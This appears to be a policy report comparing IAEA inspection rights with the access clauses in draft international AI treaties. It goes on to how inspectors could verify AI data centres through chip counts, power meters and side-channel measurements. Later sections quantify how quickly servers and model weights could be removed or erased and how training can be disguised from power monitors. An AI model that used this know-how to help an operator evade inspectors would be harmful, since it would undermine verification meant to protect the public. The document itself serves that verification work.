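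The objection about reasons is weak, because Article 4.c requires the IAEA to state its reasons but not to prove them. The objection about past activity is a little stronger, because most of a declaration under the protocol describes current work. But uranium used secretly twenty years ago may still exist, and the state has to account for it. An abandoned workshop can therefore give the IAEA reason to question whether the state's current declaration is complete.

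### Arbitration and urgent action

If consultations fail, either side can ask for arbitration. The IAEA and the state each appoint one arbitrator, and those two choose a chairman. If either side fails to appoint its arbitrator within 30 days, or the two arbitrators cannot agree on a chairman within another 30 days, either side can ask the president of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. A decision requires the votes of at least two arbitrators and binds both sides.

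Arbitration is a fair way to settle what a clause means, but it is far too slow to protect evidence. If the government refused the second visit to the warehouse on 21 April and asked for arbitration the next day, it could wait until 22 May to name its arbitrator. The two arbitrators would then have until 21 June to choose a chairman, and the tribunal would still have to agree on its procedure and hear the case.

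Paragraph 18 prevents a state from using arbitration to stall. If the Board decides, on a report from the director general, that access is essential and urgent, the state must act without delay, even if a tribunal is already considering the dispute.

However, the Board has to decide that the action is needed to verify that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. That is easy to argue for a building where someone may have processed uranium, but harder for a workshop suspected only of making centrifuge parts, which may never have held uranium. The Board could reason that undeclared centrifuges point to undeclared uranium somewhere else, but a state would probably contest this.

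### Findings by the Board and referral to the Security Council

If the state still refuses, the Board can find under paragraph 19 that the IAEA is unable to verify that the state has not diverted nuclear material. This finding does not require proof of diversion, which suits a refusal well because the state itself has prevented the agency from getting that proof. Before acting, the Board must consider how much assurance other safeguards measures provide and give the state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it.

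The Board can also find the state in non-compliance, a more serious charge. As *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* points out, the term has no agreed definition and does not appear in the NPT or in safeguards agreements. The IAEA's 2022 glossary, which has no legal status, defines it as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement. A state could argue that refusing a visit breaches only the protocol. That argument is weak because the two instruments work together, and the Board can avoid it by relying on paragraph 19.

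Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, its founding treaty, the Board must call on a non-compliant state to correct the problem and must report the matter to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Goldschmidt (2008), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, notes in *IAEA Safeguards* that the Statute sets no deadline for this report and that referral does not have to lead to punishment. In 2004, after Libya had given up its weapon programme, the Board reported it "for information purposes only", and the Council welcomed Libya's decision in a statement.

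The IAEA's own penalties are modest. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of equipment and material it has supplied, and suspend a state's membership rights. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto either.

The Board can combine these steps. In June 2026 it passed a resolution on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (IAEA, 2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. In it, the Board recalled its finding of non-compliance a year earlier, repeated that the IAEA could not rule out diversion, and called access to Iran's declared nuclear material essential and urgent. It left open when it would report to the Security Council. In November, Western governments were still pressing Iran to let inspectors return to its bombed nuclear sites, according to Murphy's *West presses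 Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (2026).

The procedure can clearly establish that a state is in the wrong, but inspectors' access depends on how much pressure other governments are willing to apply.

### Powers that inspectors lack

A state can admit every inspector and still withhold a good deal of information, because the protocol does not let the IAEA compel anyone to answer questions. Inspectors may talk to the staff they meet, but they cannot insist on seeing the engineer who designed a machine or the official who ordered it.

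Goldschmidt points out that an interview is of little use if it happens months after the request, in a government office, with officials in the room and the state filming it.

Inspectors also have no general right to procurement documents, such as purchase orders, contracts and letters to suppliers. At a declared factory they can examine production and shipping records, which show what the factory made and sent out but not necessarily what it bought. The protocol also does not require a state to hand over original documents, although a laboratory might learn from the paper, ink or handwriting who wrote them and when.

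Military sites are not exempt from complementary access, but where the state has declared nothing, the IAEA needs grounds for access and has to take samples first. Goldschmidt explains that at Parchin, an Iranian military site, the agency agreed to a voluntary "visit" instead of requesting complementary access because a visit let inspectors look around, which was more than the agency's legal right would have given it.

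This is a serious gap when the work is on the weapon itself. Engineers can test a bomb's conventional explosives or electronics without any nuclear material, so swipe samples may find nothing.

An inspector who is refused access needs a clause that the state has accepted, so an explicit new power would be much more useful than the IAEA's existing rights under its Statute. The Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data and to any person" where necessary. Goldschmidt argues that a safeguards agreement cannot override these rights, since the NPT requires such agreements to be in accordance with the Statute. But the Statute grants the rights only to the extent relevant to each arrangement, and states negotiated detailed limits in the agreements and the protocol. Goldschmidt acknowledges that the secretariat has not felt able to use the wider rights in practice.

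### A temporary protocol for non-compliant states

Goldschmidt's solution is a "Temporary Complementary Protocol", which would apply only after the IAEA had reported a state for non-compliance.

| Subject | Additional Protocol | Proposed temporary protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | No right to compel them | Access to individuals within 24 hours, with the right to record |
| Documents | Certain records at some declared places | Originals and copies of relevant documents |
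| Locations specified by the IAEA | A question or inconsistency, and samples first | Neither condition |
| Requests to clarify a declaration | No deadline for the state's answer | 24 hours |
| Wide-area environmental sampling | Only after Board approval | No such approval |
| Rejecting an inspector | The state need not give reasons | The state must give reasons, and the director general decides |

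The Security Council would first adopt a general resolution that named no country. If the IAEA later reported a state for non-compliance and asked for the extra powers, the Council would adopt a binding resolution imposing the temporary protocol. The director general would report within 60 days on whether the state was cooperating. If it was not, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment, reprocessing and related work. If the state was still not cooperating after another 60 days, all countries would have to stop supplying it with military equipment.

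The temporary protocol would end once the Board confirmed that the issues behind it had been resolved.

The proposal's main advantage is that governments would agree on the rules before they knew which country the rules would apply to. Goldschmidt argues that if the general resolution had existed before 2003, the Board would most likely have reported Iran in November 2003, more than two years earlier than it did.

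But the Council has never adopted the resolution, and even if it did, each later step would need a new vote, which a permanent member could veto to protect an ally. The powers would also come late, because a finding of non-compliance usually follows years of argument, and interviews are most useful early, before people have agreed on a story.

### Objections based on sovereignty

Many governments would resist such powers. They fought hard in Committee 24 over much milder ones, such as visits at short notice. A later Board committee on strengthening safeguards, which ended in 2007, could not agree on whether new measures were needed.

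The legal objection is that a state is bound only by what it has accepted. Goldschmidt concedes that the Board cannot add duties by resolution, so the proposal depends on the Security Council, whose binding decisions every UN member has agreed to carry out. That makes the method lawful, but it is unequal because the five permanent members all have nuclear weapons and can veto any measure against themselves. This is a fair complaint about who would use the power, though it does not show that inspectors do not need it.

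Governments also worry about spying. An inspector who can go anywhere on a military base may learn about radars, missiles or troop movements that have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt would keep managed access for these sites, which should address most of this concern as long as the IAEA still decides what it needs to see.

Compelled interviews are harder to defend. Many legal systems protect people from being forced to incriminate themselves, and a scientist who answers honestly may be punished after the inspectors leave. Interviewing people abroad could reduce the danger, and in 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis outside Iraq. But a scientist whose parents or children stay behind may still be afraid to talk. A rule against punishing witnesses would help only if somebody could enforce it.

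Limiting the extra powers to non-compliant states is probably the only version that states might accept, since a government that expects to follow the rules would lose little by supporting it. But the IAEA would still lack these powers while it was trying to find out whether a state had broken the rules.

### States that decline the protocol or stop applying it

A state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement may decline the protocol altogether, or apply it provisionally before bringing it into force and later stop. Iran applied it provisionally and gave one week's notice before stopping, according to the IAEA (2021). Iran has not applied its protocol or allowed any complementary access since February 2021, as the director general reported in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026).

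A protocol in force is hard to leave because it has no withdrawal clause, and the safeguards agreement it depends on lasts as long as the state belongs to the NPT. To end the protocol lawfully and unilaterally, the state would have to leave the NPT, which requires three months' notice and a statement of the extraordinary events behind the decision.

If a state has no Additional Protocol, the IAEA can still conclude that the state's declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, provided inspectors can verify it. But the IAEA cannot give credible assurance that the state has no undeclared material or activities. This limit does not imply that the state is hiding anything, and most of the states concerned have little or no nuclear industry.

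The result is somewhat unfair to states that accept the protocol. If one of them refuses a visit, the Board can find it in breach. A state that never joined is not subject to these visits, and the IAEA needs an invitation or a special inspection to enter an undeclared building there.

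## Access rights in proposals for international AI agreements

No international agreement gives inspectors the right to enter AI data centres. Several proposals would create one, and two contain treaty text detailed enough to compare with the Additional Protocol clause by clause. Under both, inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after a council of governments had approved the visit. The IAEA does not need such approval for complementary access.

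### The two draft agreements

Both texts are linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks. The earlier text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, was published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and would create an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) offers a version with many of the same clauses for a coalition led by the United States and China.

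Both the ISIA draft and the coalition draft ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, a limit that some 2025 models already exceeded. Governments would also have to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities. A cluster counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would monitor these clusters continuously. Challenge inspections are meant for whatever a state has not declared, such as a hidden cluster or a banned research project.

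| | Complementary access | Chemical Weapons Convention | ISIA draft | Coalition draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | On nuclear sites, no particular doubt; elsewhere, usually a question or inconsistency | A party's concern about possible non-compliance | Credible information about dangerous AI activities | The same |
| Who authorises | IAEA secretariat | No approval needed, but three quarters of the Executive Council can stop it | Majority of a 15-member council | Consensus of a council made up of the US and China |
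| Notice | At least 24 hours, or two hours or less on a site | At least 12 hours before inspectors reach the country, then up to 108 hours before they enter the site | Access within 24 hours of the call | The same |
| Place | Five groups of places | Any facility or location | Any suspected site | The same |
| Activities | Listed for each kind of place | Set out in an annex | Not listed | Not listed |
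| Watching exits | No right | Vehicles | Vehicles and people | Vehicles and people |
| Yearly limit | None | None | 20 per country | 20 per country |
| Choice of inspectors | Silence for three months counts as acceptance | Silence for 30 days counts as acceptance | Inspected and requesting states must both approve | The same |
| Secrets | Managed access | Managed access | Inspectors pass on only what is pertinent | The same, but the US and China receive all inspection results |

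The ISIA draft has no equivalent to the IAEA's right to enter any building on a nuclear site without grounds for suspicion. If there were an unexplained hall next to a declared data centre, the proposed agency would apparently need credible information and a council vote to enter it. Iraq exploited this kind of gap in IAEA safeguards, and Committee 24 closed it in the Additional Protocol.

### Credible information as the trigger

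The drafts define dangerous AI activities broadly, as those that substantially increase the risk that someone creates superintelligence. This definition covers both hidden chips and banned research. The drafts do not define "credible".

Under Article X of the If Anyone Builds It text, the information would come mainly from governments' own intelligence and from whistleblowers, whom member states would have to protect from retaliation and offer asylum. This emphasis is sensible, since *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concludes that secret data centres are the hardest problem for verification, and that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find covert projects.

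The IAEA can request access on weaker evidence than the draft AI agreements would require. Suppose a country declares 10,000 AI chips but trade records show that it imported 12,000. An agency with the IAEA's powers could treat the gap as an inconsistency, ask the country about it, and then request access to a warehouse where it had reason to think the missing chips were. Under the AI drafts, someone would first have to persuade a council that the records indicated hidden chips rather than a clerical error.

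A government with concerns can first ask the other state for an explanation under Article XI. That state must acknowledge the concern within 36 hours and clarify it within five days. Scher and colleagues took this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days. Article X does not require this step, so a government could go straight to the council if it feared that a question would alert the other state.

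### Who has to approve the visit

The ISIA draft gives five of the council's 15 seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the agency's members elect the other ten. A majority approves a challenge inspection and no member has a veto, so eight governments could send inspectors into the United States or China against its will. This is a strong formal right of access, but it makes either country seem unlikely to sign.

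By contrast, the coalition draft's council starts with only the United States and China, and both must agree to every inspection. Either could block an inspection of its own sites, so challenge inspections are in effect voluntary for the two countries that matter most. Scher and colleagues model the council on what they call the NPT's Board of Governors, but the IAEA's Board has no vetoes and does not vote on individual visits.

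The coalition draft tries to compensate for this by letting each of the two powers run its own verification effort, based on its intelligence services, which may be the most either would accept. But satellite images don't show the inside of a building, and cooperation between two rivals can end abruptly. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear arsenals also relied on a two-country commission that decided by consensus, and Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2023, as *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes.

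The approval rule looks stranger beside Article XII, which allows any member state to take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against a project to build superintelligence. These actions are a last resort and require credible evidence, but the council reviews them only afterwards. Under the coalition draft, China would need American consent to inspect an American data centre but could attack it without that consent. If inspections were easier to obtain, a frightened government could try one before resorting to sabotage or force.

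### The model is the Chemical Weapons Convention

Scher and colleagues say they modelled their challenge inspection on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, any member state can request an inspection of any location in another member state to resolve a question about possible non-compliance. The treaty's secretariat sends the inspectors, but it cannot start a challenge inspection itself.

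The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision. The council has 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes, and it goes ahead if 11 members abstain or are absent.

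The AI drafts reverse this rule, so an inspection goes ahead only if the council approves it. In the ISIA draft, eight of the 15 members could block an inspection by doing nothing. The drafts also let the accused state vote if it has a seat, and set no deadline for the decision. An ally could delay the vote while the accused state, which might well be at the meeting, emptied the building.

The AI drafts change the convention's voting rule so that abstentions help the suspect instead of the inspectors. This is a bad change, because a government that doubts the evidence or wants to avoid offending a trading partner will often abstain.

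### Twenty-four hours with the exits watched

The notice periods in the two AI drafts are closer to those for complementary access than to those in the convention. Both drafts require access within 24 hours of the call for an inspection. The convention requires the secretariat to notify the inspected state at least 12 hours before the inspectors land, and the state then has up to 108 hours to let them into the site, so access can take five days even with the minimum notice.

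The AI drafts also differ from the Additional Protocol in treating 24 hours as a maximum, within which the state must grant access and may do so immediately. Under the Protocol, 24 hours is the minimum notice, so the IAEA may not insist on coming sooner.

Under the AI drafts, officials may keep the site under surveillance while the inspectors wait, and may inspect any people or vehicles that leave. The IAEA has no such right. The convention allows inspectors to search departing vehicles but exempts people and their private cars. The AI drafts remove this exemption, presumably because someone could carry out a trained model on a small drive. Exit inspections would not stop anyone from sending the same files over a network.

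The watch is useful only if officials reach the site soon after the call. The ISIA draft gives this job to the agency or any member state, the coalition draft only to member states. Neither draft's Article X specifies how foreign officials would get visas in time or what would authorize them to search a private citizen. In the United States, at least, the constitutional limits on searches would apply here too.

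### Approved inspectors and a limit of 20 visits

The inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the team. Lists agreed in advance are meant to speed this up, but the text sets no deadline for approving a name, and silence does not count as consent. A government could keep its list so short that nobody on it was ever available. The Additional Protocol's rule that silence counts as acceptance would solve most of this problem.

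There is also a gap when the council acts on analysis by the agency's own staff, because no state made the request and so nobody can give the second approval.

Under both AI drafts, each country can receive at most 20 challenge inspections a year. The ISIA draft lets a majority of the council change this limit, while the coalition draft requires consensus. The Additional Protocol has no such limit. Both AI drafts describe their numbers as best guesses.

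Negotiators have disagreed before about how many inspections to allow. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could bear, and that neither came from a seismologist. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

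An annual cap on visits protects a country from harassment, but the same cap for every country would ignore differences in size. Twenty visits would be many for Luxembourg and few for the United States. A cap also gives a country that is violating the agreement a reason to plant false tips, so that inspectors use up the year's visits. A better rule might exempt visits from the cap when they follow from a discrepancy in the country's own declarations.

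### What inspectors could do and what they would have to keep quiet

Neither version of Article X lists what inspectors may do once inside, and both drafts leave much of the detail to annexes that nobody has written. Committee 24 needed months to agree on a list of permitted activities. Without one, a state could take the inspectors to a conference room and claim to have given access. The drafts are more specific about declared clusters, where the ISIA could use cameras, measure power use and rerun a sample of the work the operator says the chips did.

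The ISIA draft and the coalition draft both go well beyond the Additional Protocol on access to people. They provide for interviews with AI researchers and for auditors stationed inside high-risk organisations. The ISIA draft would also monitor some researchers' whereabouts, but the coalition draft drops this and would monitor only their employment. Scher and colleagues cite complementary access as a precedent for the interviews. It is a weak precedent because the IAEA cannot compel anyone to answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer one because it gives inspectors a right to interview staff with officials present.

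Secrets are less protected than in either older treaty. Inspectors must take "absolute care" and pass on only what is pertinent, but the inspected state has no stated right to cover a screen or propose a route, so it has to trust the inspectors' discretion after they have seen everything. The coalition draft weakens even that protection by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. A Dutch or Japanese company might reasonably expect both governments to obtain its secrets.

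Daley thinks this is the central problem for any AI agreement. The same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, so data that prove compliance can also reveal how fast a country could mobilise its computing power. States that fear spying restrict access, which leaves doubts that opponents at home use to demand more access. Daley's outline is closer to complementary access than the MIRI drafts are. Under it, a secretariat run jointly by the United States and China would compare computer records with chip inventories and request managed access when the evidence suggested a violation.

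### A secretariat or a rival state

The IAEA can request complementary access without any government having to accuse another. Most visits are routine, and a state can accept one without admitting that anybody suspects it. The secretariat can follow up on small doubts, including doubts about a powerful country's ally. But it depends on member governments for its budget and much of its information, and may avoid conflict with them.

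A rival state has better intelligence and a strong motive to use it. But a state that requests an inspection starts a public quarrel, may expose its source, and will look foolish if inspectors find nothing. These drawbacks seem to be prohibitive, since no government requested a challenge inspection during the Chemical Weapons Convention's first 25 years.

The MIRI drafts combine the two methods. The council can propose an inspection based on its staff's analysis, so no state has to make the accusation. But governments still have to vote for the inspection, and under the coalition draft they cannot approve one against a superpower's wishes. It would be better to let the technical staff start ordinary visits on their own authority and keep the council for disputes, as the IAEA does.

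### Who has inspected under past treaties

In April 2026, Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre brought together about 60 people to look for lessons for AI in its arms control data. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, examines 99 verification mechanisms in treaties from 1959 to 2015. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same data and reports more of the counts.

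| | Treaties between two states | Treaties among several states |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | 61 | 38 |
| States inspect each other | 95% | 53% |
| An international body inspects | 5% | 47% |

Two governments can inspect each other, but mutual inspection is hard to organise among a hundred, and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. International bodies also handled nine of the 13 mechanisms for challenge inspections, although they ran only about a fifth of all mechanisms. This supports the ISIA draft's choice of an international inspectorate. However, 13 is a small sample, and the figures cover what treaties provided for rather than which inspections worked.

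Both MIRI drafts forbid members to interfere with each other's satellites and other national means of surveillance, or to conceal activities from that surveillance. In the Uppsala data, all ten non-interference clauses and all seven bans on concealment come from treaties between two states, so this clause would be unusual in an agreement with more members.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that an AI treaty should not depend on one state's willingness to accuse another, because states don't request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They propose a new organisation with three layers of verification. The first is a network that would monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. The second is inspections of top-tier facilities, either routinely or to examine anomalies. The third is challenge inspections, which certain anomalies in computing would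 trigger automatically.

Suppose a declared data centre reported that its chips were idle while it was drawing 80 megawatts from the grid. Under an automatic rule, inspectors would visit without a vote. Governments would have accepted the rule before they knew whom it would affect, which is also an advantage of Goldschmidt's temporary protocol for nuclear inspections.

The argument is convincing for monitored facilities, but less so for a secret data centre with its own power station, which might never appear in the network's data. To find one, the agency would still need an informant or a foreign intelligence service. With a fixed trigger, a cheat also knows exactly how much it can do without being inspected, and a trigger that is too sensitive will lead to inspections of cryptocurrency mines. An AI agency would therefore want both automatic triggers and a secretariat that can use its judgement.

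Chennery and colleagues recommend a slower start, in which governments first oversee AI laboratories through bilateral arrangements and prepare an international inspectorate for later. Staffing alone may delay the inspectorate. The IAEA and the chemical weapons inspectorate pay their inspectors $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

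### The dispute over an "IAEA for AI"

The idea of copying the IAEA for AI became popular in 2023, and critics soon attacked it. In AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, Horowitz and Kahn object that AI is useful for almost everything and fairly easy to obtain. Unlike plutonium, many advanced models can be downloaded and modified by anyone.

Other critics argue that governments do not agree on the danger, that software is intangible, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, replies that testing new models can supply evidence about the danger, that a trained model may be intangible but training one takes expensive chips and a great deal of electricity, and that the IAEA is a success by most assessments. Belfield adds that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three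 companies, whereas each of the sensitive goods on the nuclear suppliers' list has between six and 59 manufacturers.

On access rights, Belfield's argument is more convincing as long as the most dangerous training needs large data centres, because inspectors can visit a building with thousands of chips. Horowitz and Kahn are right about what happens after training, because no right of entry can recover a model that people have already copied. Belfield concedes that the case would weaken if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made big clusters unnecessary.

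*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* raises a harder objection. It finds no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute, which is a reason to doubt that the United States and China would ever sign. Well-drafted access clauses cannot remove that doubt, but they can make signing easier by showing each side what it would have to reveal.

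Some supporters borrow only parts of the IAEA. Wasil, writing in Lawfare, recommends its verification methods as a possible model. Krawec (2026) complains that critics usually reject the whole organisation. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec's paper, assesses 24 of its tools separately. A public database of news, trade data and research papers could start now, for example, while compulsory lists of the hardware in data centres would need a central body with power to demand them.

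Physical inspection is the least speculative of these tools. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as currently deployable, limited mainly by the labour it takes. The survey also cites a framework for AI audits whose highest level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of hardware and monitoring designed to catch deliberate deception. The framework's designers consider that level not yet feasible, so governments could not yet rely on inspectors to catch determined deception.

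Belfield proposes an International AI Agency that would grow out of national testing institutes and shared standards, then try remote monitoring. It would leave inspections until last, running trials at data centres in its fifth phase with the host state's permission. A rival proposal is to certify whether a country regulates its companies properly, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does, instead of inspecting the companies directly. Both would be easier to accept than the MIRI drafts, but they offer little protection against a government that is itself cheating.

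### Official proposals in late 2026

Governments have begun to discuss verification but have not offered inspectors a right of entry. On 22 September 2026 the Dutch government published a statement by leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the statement asks UN members to consider a new international body to set standards, "verify compliance" and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds. The statement also calls for outside experts to have enough access to companies' new AI models to assess them before release, which is different from a right to enter any building in the country.

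The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan or India. *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* (Hallas, 2026) says the call echoes a proposal by the AI company Anthropic for a global body.

At a United Nations meeting on AI in July, Secretary-General António Guterres had already urged common methods for verifying the most advanced systems. Stanciuc also reports that in the week of the 21-country statement, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming G20 presidency.

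## How the nuclear access rights would work at a data centre

Inspectors with the IAEA's rights could often establish whether a building holds undeclared AI chips, but rarely what the chips had computed before the visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats hidden chips and the misuse of declared chips as separate problems. Access to the right building largely solves the problem of hidden chips, but detecting misuse takes measurements and records that cover weeks or months.

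A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its answers. Using the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Training and inference run on the same chips, so an inspector looking at a rack of servers cannot tell a banned training run from a chatbot answering requests.

### Sites, suppliers and hidden clusters

A declared data centre, with its neighbouring halls, substation, cooling plant and offices, would be the equivalent of a nuclear site. The IAEA's right to enter any building on a nuclear site would work well at a data centre.

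A boundary on a map defines an AI site less well than a nuclear one, because fibre-optic cables can connect chips in different cities. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that several clusters of about 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together. A declaration would therefore need to list the fast network links between data centres as well as the buildings around each one.

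The equivalent of declared locations without nuclear material would be companies that supply data centres but don't run AI themselves, and the most important of these are chip manufacturers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need. These companies' production and shipping records would show how many chips exist and who first received them. The nuclear rules require a question or inconsistency before each visit, but this requirement makes little sense for a handful of very large factories, which could easily receive routine visits.

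A cooling supplier's delivery records could lead inspectors to an undeclared building. But hospitals, hotels and supermarkets buy the same air-cooled chillers as small data centres. Cooling towers are a better lead, because they make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts and look out of place on a small building.

A suspected hidden cluster would be a location specified by the inspectorate. How easily anyone could find it depends on its size:

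| H100 chips | Power | Outward signs | Weight of servers | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 1.6 tonnes | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hotel | 16 tonnes | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | 163 tonnes | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Difficult to conceal | 1,625 tonnes | 7 hours |

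The power figures and outward signs come from Koopmanschap and Barten. The weights are based on Nvidia's eight-chip server, which weighs about 130 kilograms. The last column shows how soon each cluster could reach the training limit in the MIRI treaty drafts, if each chip achieves 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second.

In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A container with 100 chips would be nearly impossible to spot from outside, yet it could break the limit in less than a year. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips cannot be ruled out if a state actively hides them.

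Tracing chips from the factory helps, but the records have gaps. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It matched only 15% of the total to specific buildings, though it looked only for large facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

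### How long the evidence lasts

An owner who has prepared can remove a data centre's servers in a day, though not its power lines, transformers and cooling plants. A cluster of 10,000 chips fills 1,250 eight-chip servers. If two people need 15 minutes to unplug a server and wheel it to a lorry, the job takes 625 person-hours. Thirty people working at a time could finish in 21 hours and fill nine 20-tonne lorries. So 24 hours' notice, which would not be enough to dismantle a large enrichment plant, might be enough to empty a fairly large data centre of its servers. For 100,000 chips the owner would need more than 80 lorries, which neighbours or anyone watching by satellite would probably notice.

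Digital evidence disappears much faster. An operator can stop a training run with one command. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes and fit on a single drive. Overwriting them at five gigabytes a second takes less than seven minutes. Activity logs are usually much smaller, so overwriting them takes less time. If the operator has encrypted the weights, deleting the key makes them unreadable almost at once.

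Even the two-hour rule for nuclear sites leaves ample time for all this. Any notice period long enough for staff to let inspectors into the building would also give the operator time to destroy a log. At declared data centres, the inspectorate would therefore need instruments that were already recording before it gave notice.

### Counting chips

Inspectors could start by looking at the number of racks, the size of the power supply and the cooling capacity, which give a rough upper limit on how many chips a hall can run. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras immediately, without new technology.

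Serial numbers make the count more precise only if they belong to the machines that carry them. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with diverting AI servers to China. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the defendants used thousands of non-working replicas to deceive the manufacturer's auditors. Before a visit by US Commerce Department inspectors, one defendant and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Constantin (2026) reported in *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* that this defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty in October and that the manufacturer's co-founder denies the charges.

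Inspectors would get a better count by testing whether the servers work. They could pick machines at random and have staff switch them on and run a short calculation that only a real AI chip could finish in time. If a tenth of the servers in a hall were dummies, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one. Inspectors could also verify each chip's identity using a secret key stored inside it, although anyone who extracted the key could impersonate the chip.

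### What power use reveals

Every operation costs energy, so an electricity meter might seem able to show how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much an operator could hide from one. The difficulty is that the energy cost of an operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work cheaply and spend the saved energy on something else. The energy limit on hidden work is:

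hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × D + ΔE] / h

Here D is the number of declared operations, and r_high and r_low are the most and least energy each one could plausibly use. ΔE is the uncertainty about overheads such as fans, and h is the least energy a hidden operation could use. Suppose the declared work uses half of a machine's capacity, each declared operation uses between 1 and 1.6 units of energy, and a hidden one uses 1. If overheads are ignored, the operator could hide work equal to 0.6 × 0.5 / 1, or 30% of the machine's capacity. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

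On real Nvidia A100 chips, the worst-case result for hidden work was 116% of capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. It falls to 5.9% if inspectors can re-run the declared work under known conditions and other restrictions apply. Even then, 5.9% of the peak capacity of 10,000 H100s would be enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about 20 days.

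The pattern of power use over time is more informative than the total. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second. Inference has no such shared cycle, because requests arrive and finish at different times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a program that tracks the training cycle even when it speeds up or slows down. The program needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

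In simulations, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the program still caught 87% of runs disguised this way within a day. The disguise also made learning less efficient, so the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result.

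These numbers are encouraging, but nobody has yet tested the method on the power supply of a real data centre. An operator might also install batteries that smooth out the beat, and some innocent workloads have a similar beat. An alarm would be a good reason to ask the operator for an explanation, much like an inconsistency under the Additional Protocol, but it would be weak evidence of a violation.

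Measurements at the chip are more detailed. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. The hardest to detect was training only a small set of added weights, in short bursts between inference tasks. Their main classifier caught this 48% to 88% of the time, and an extra test raised that to at least 98%.

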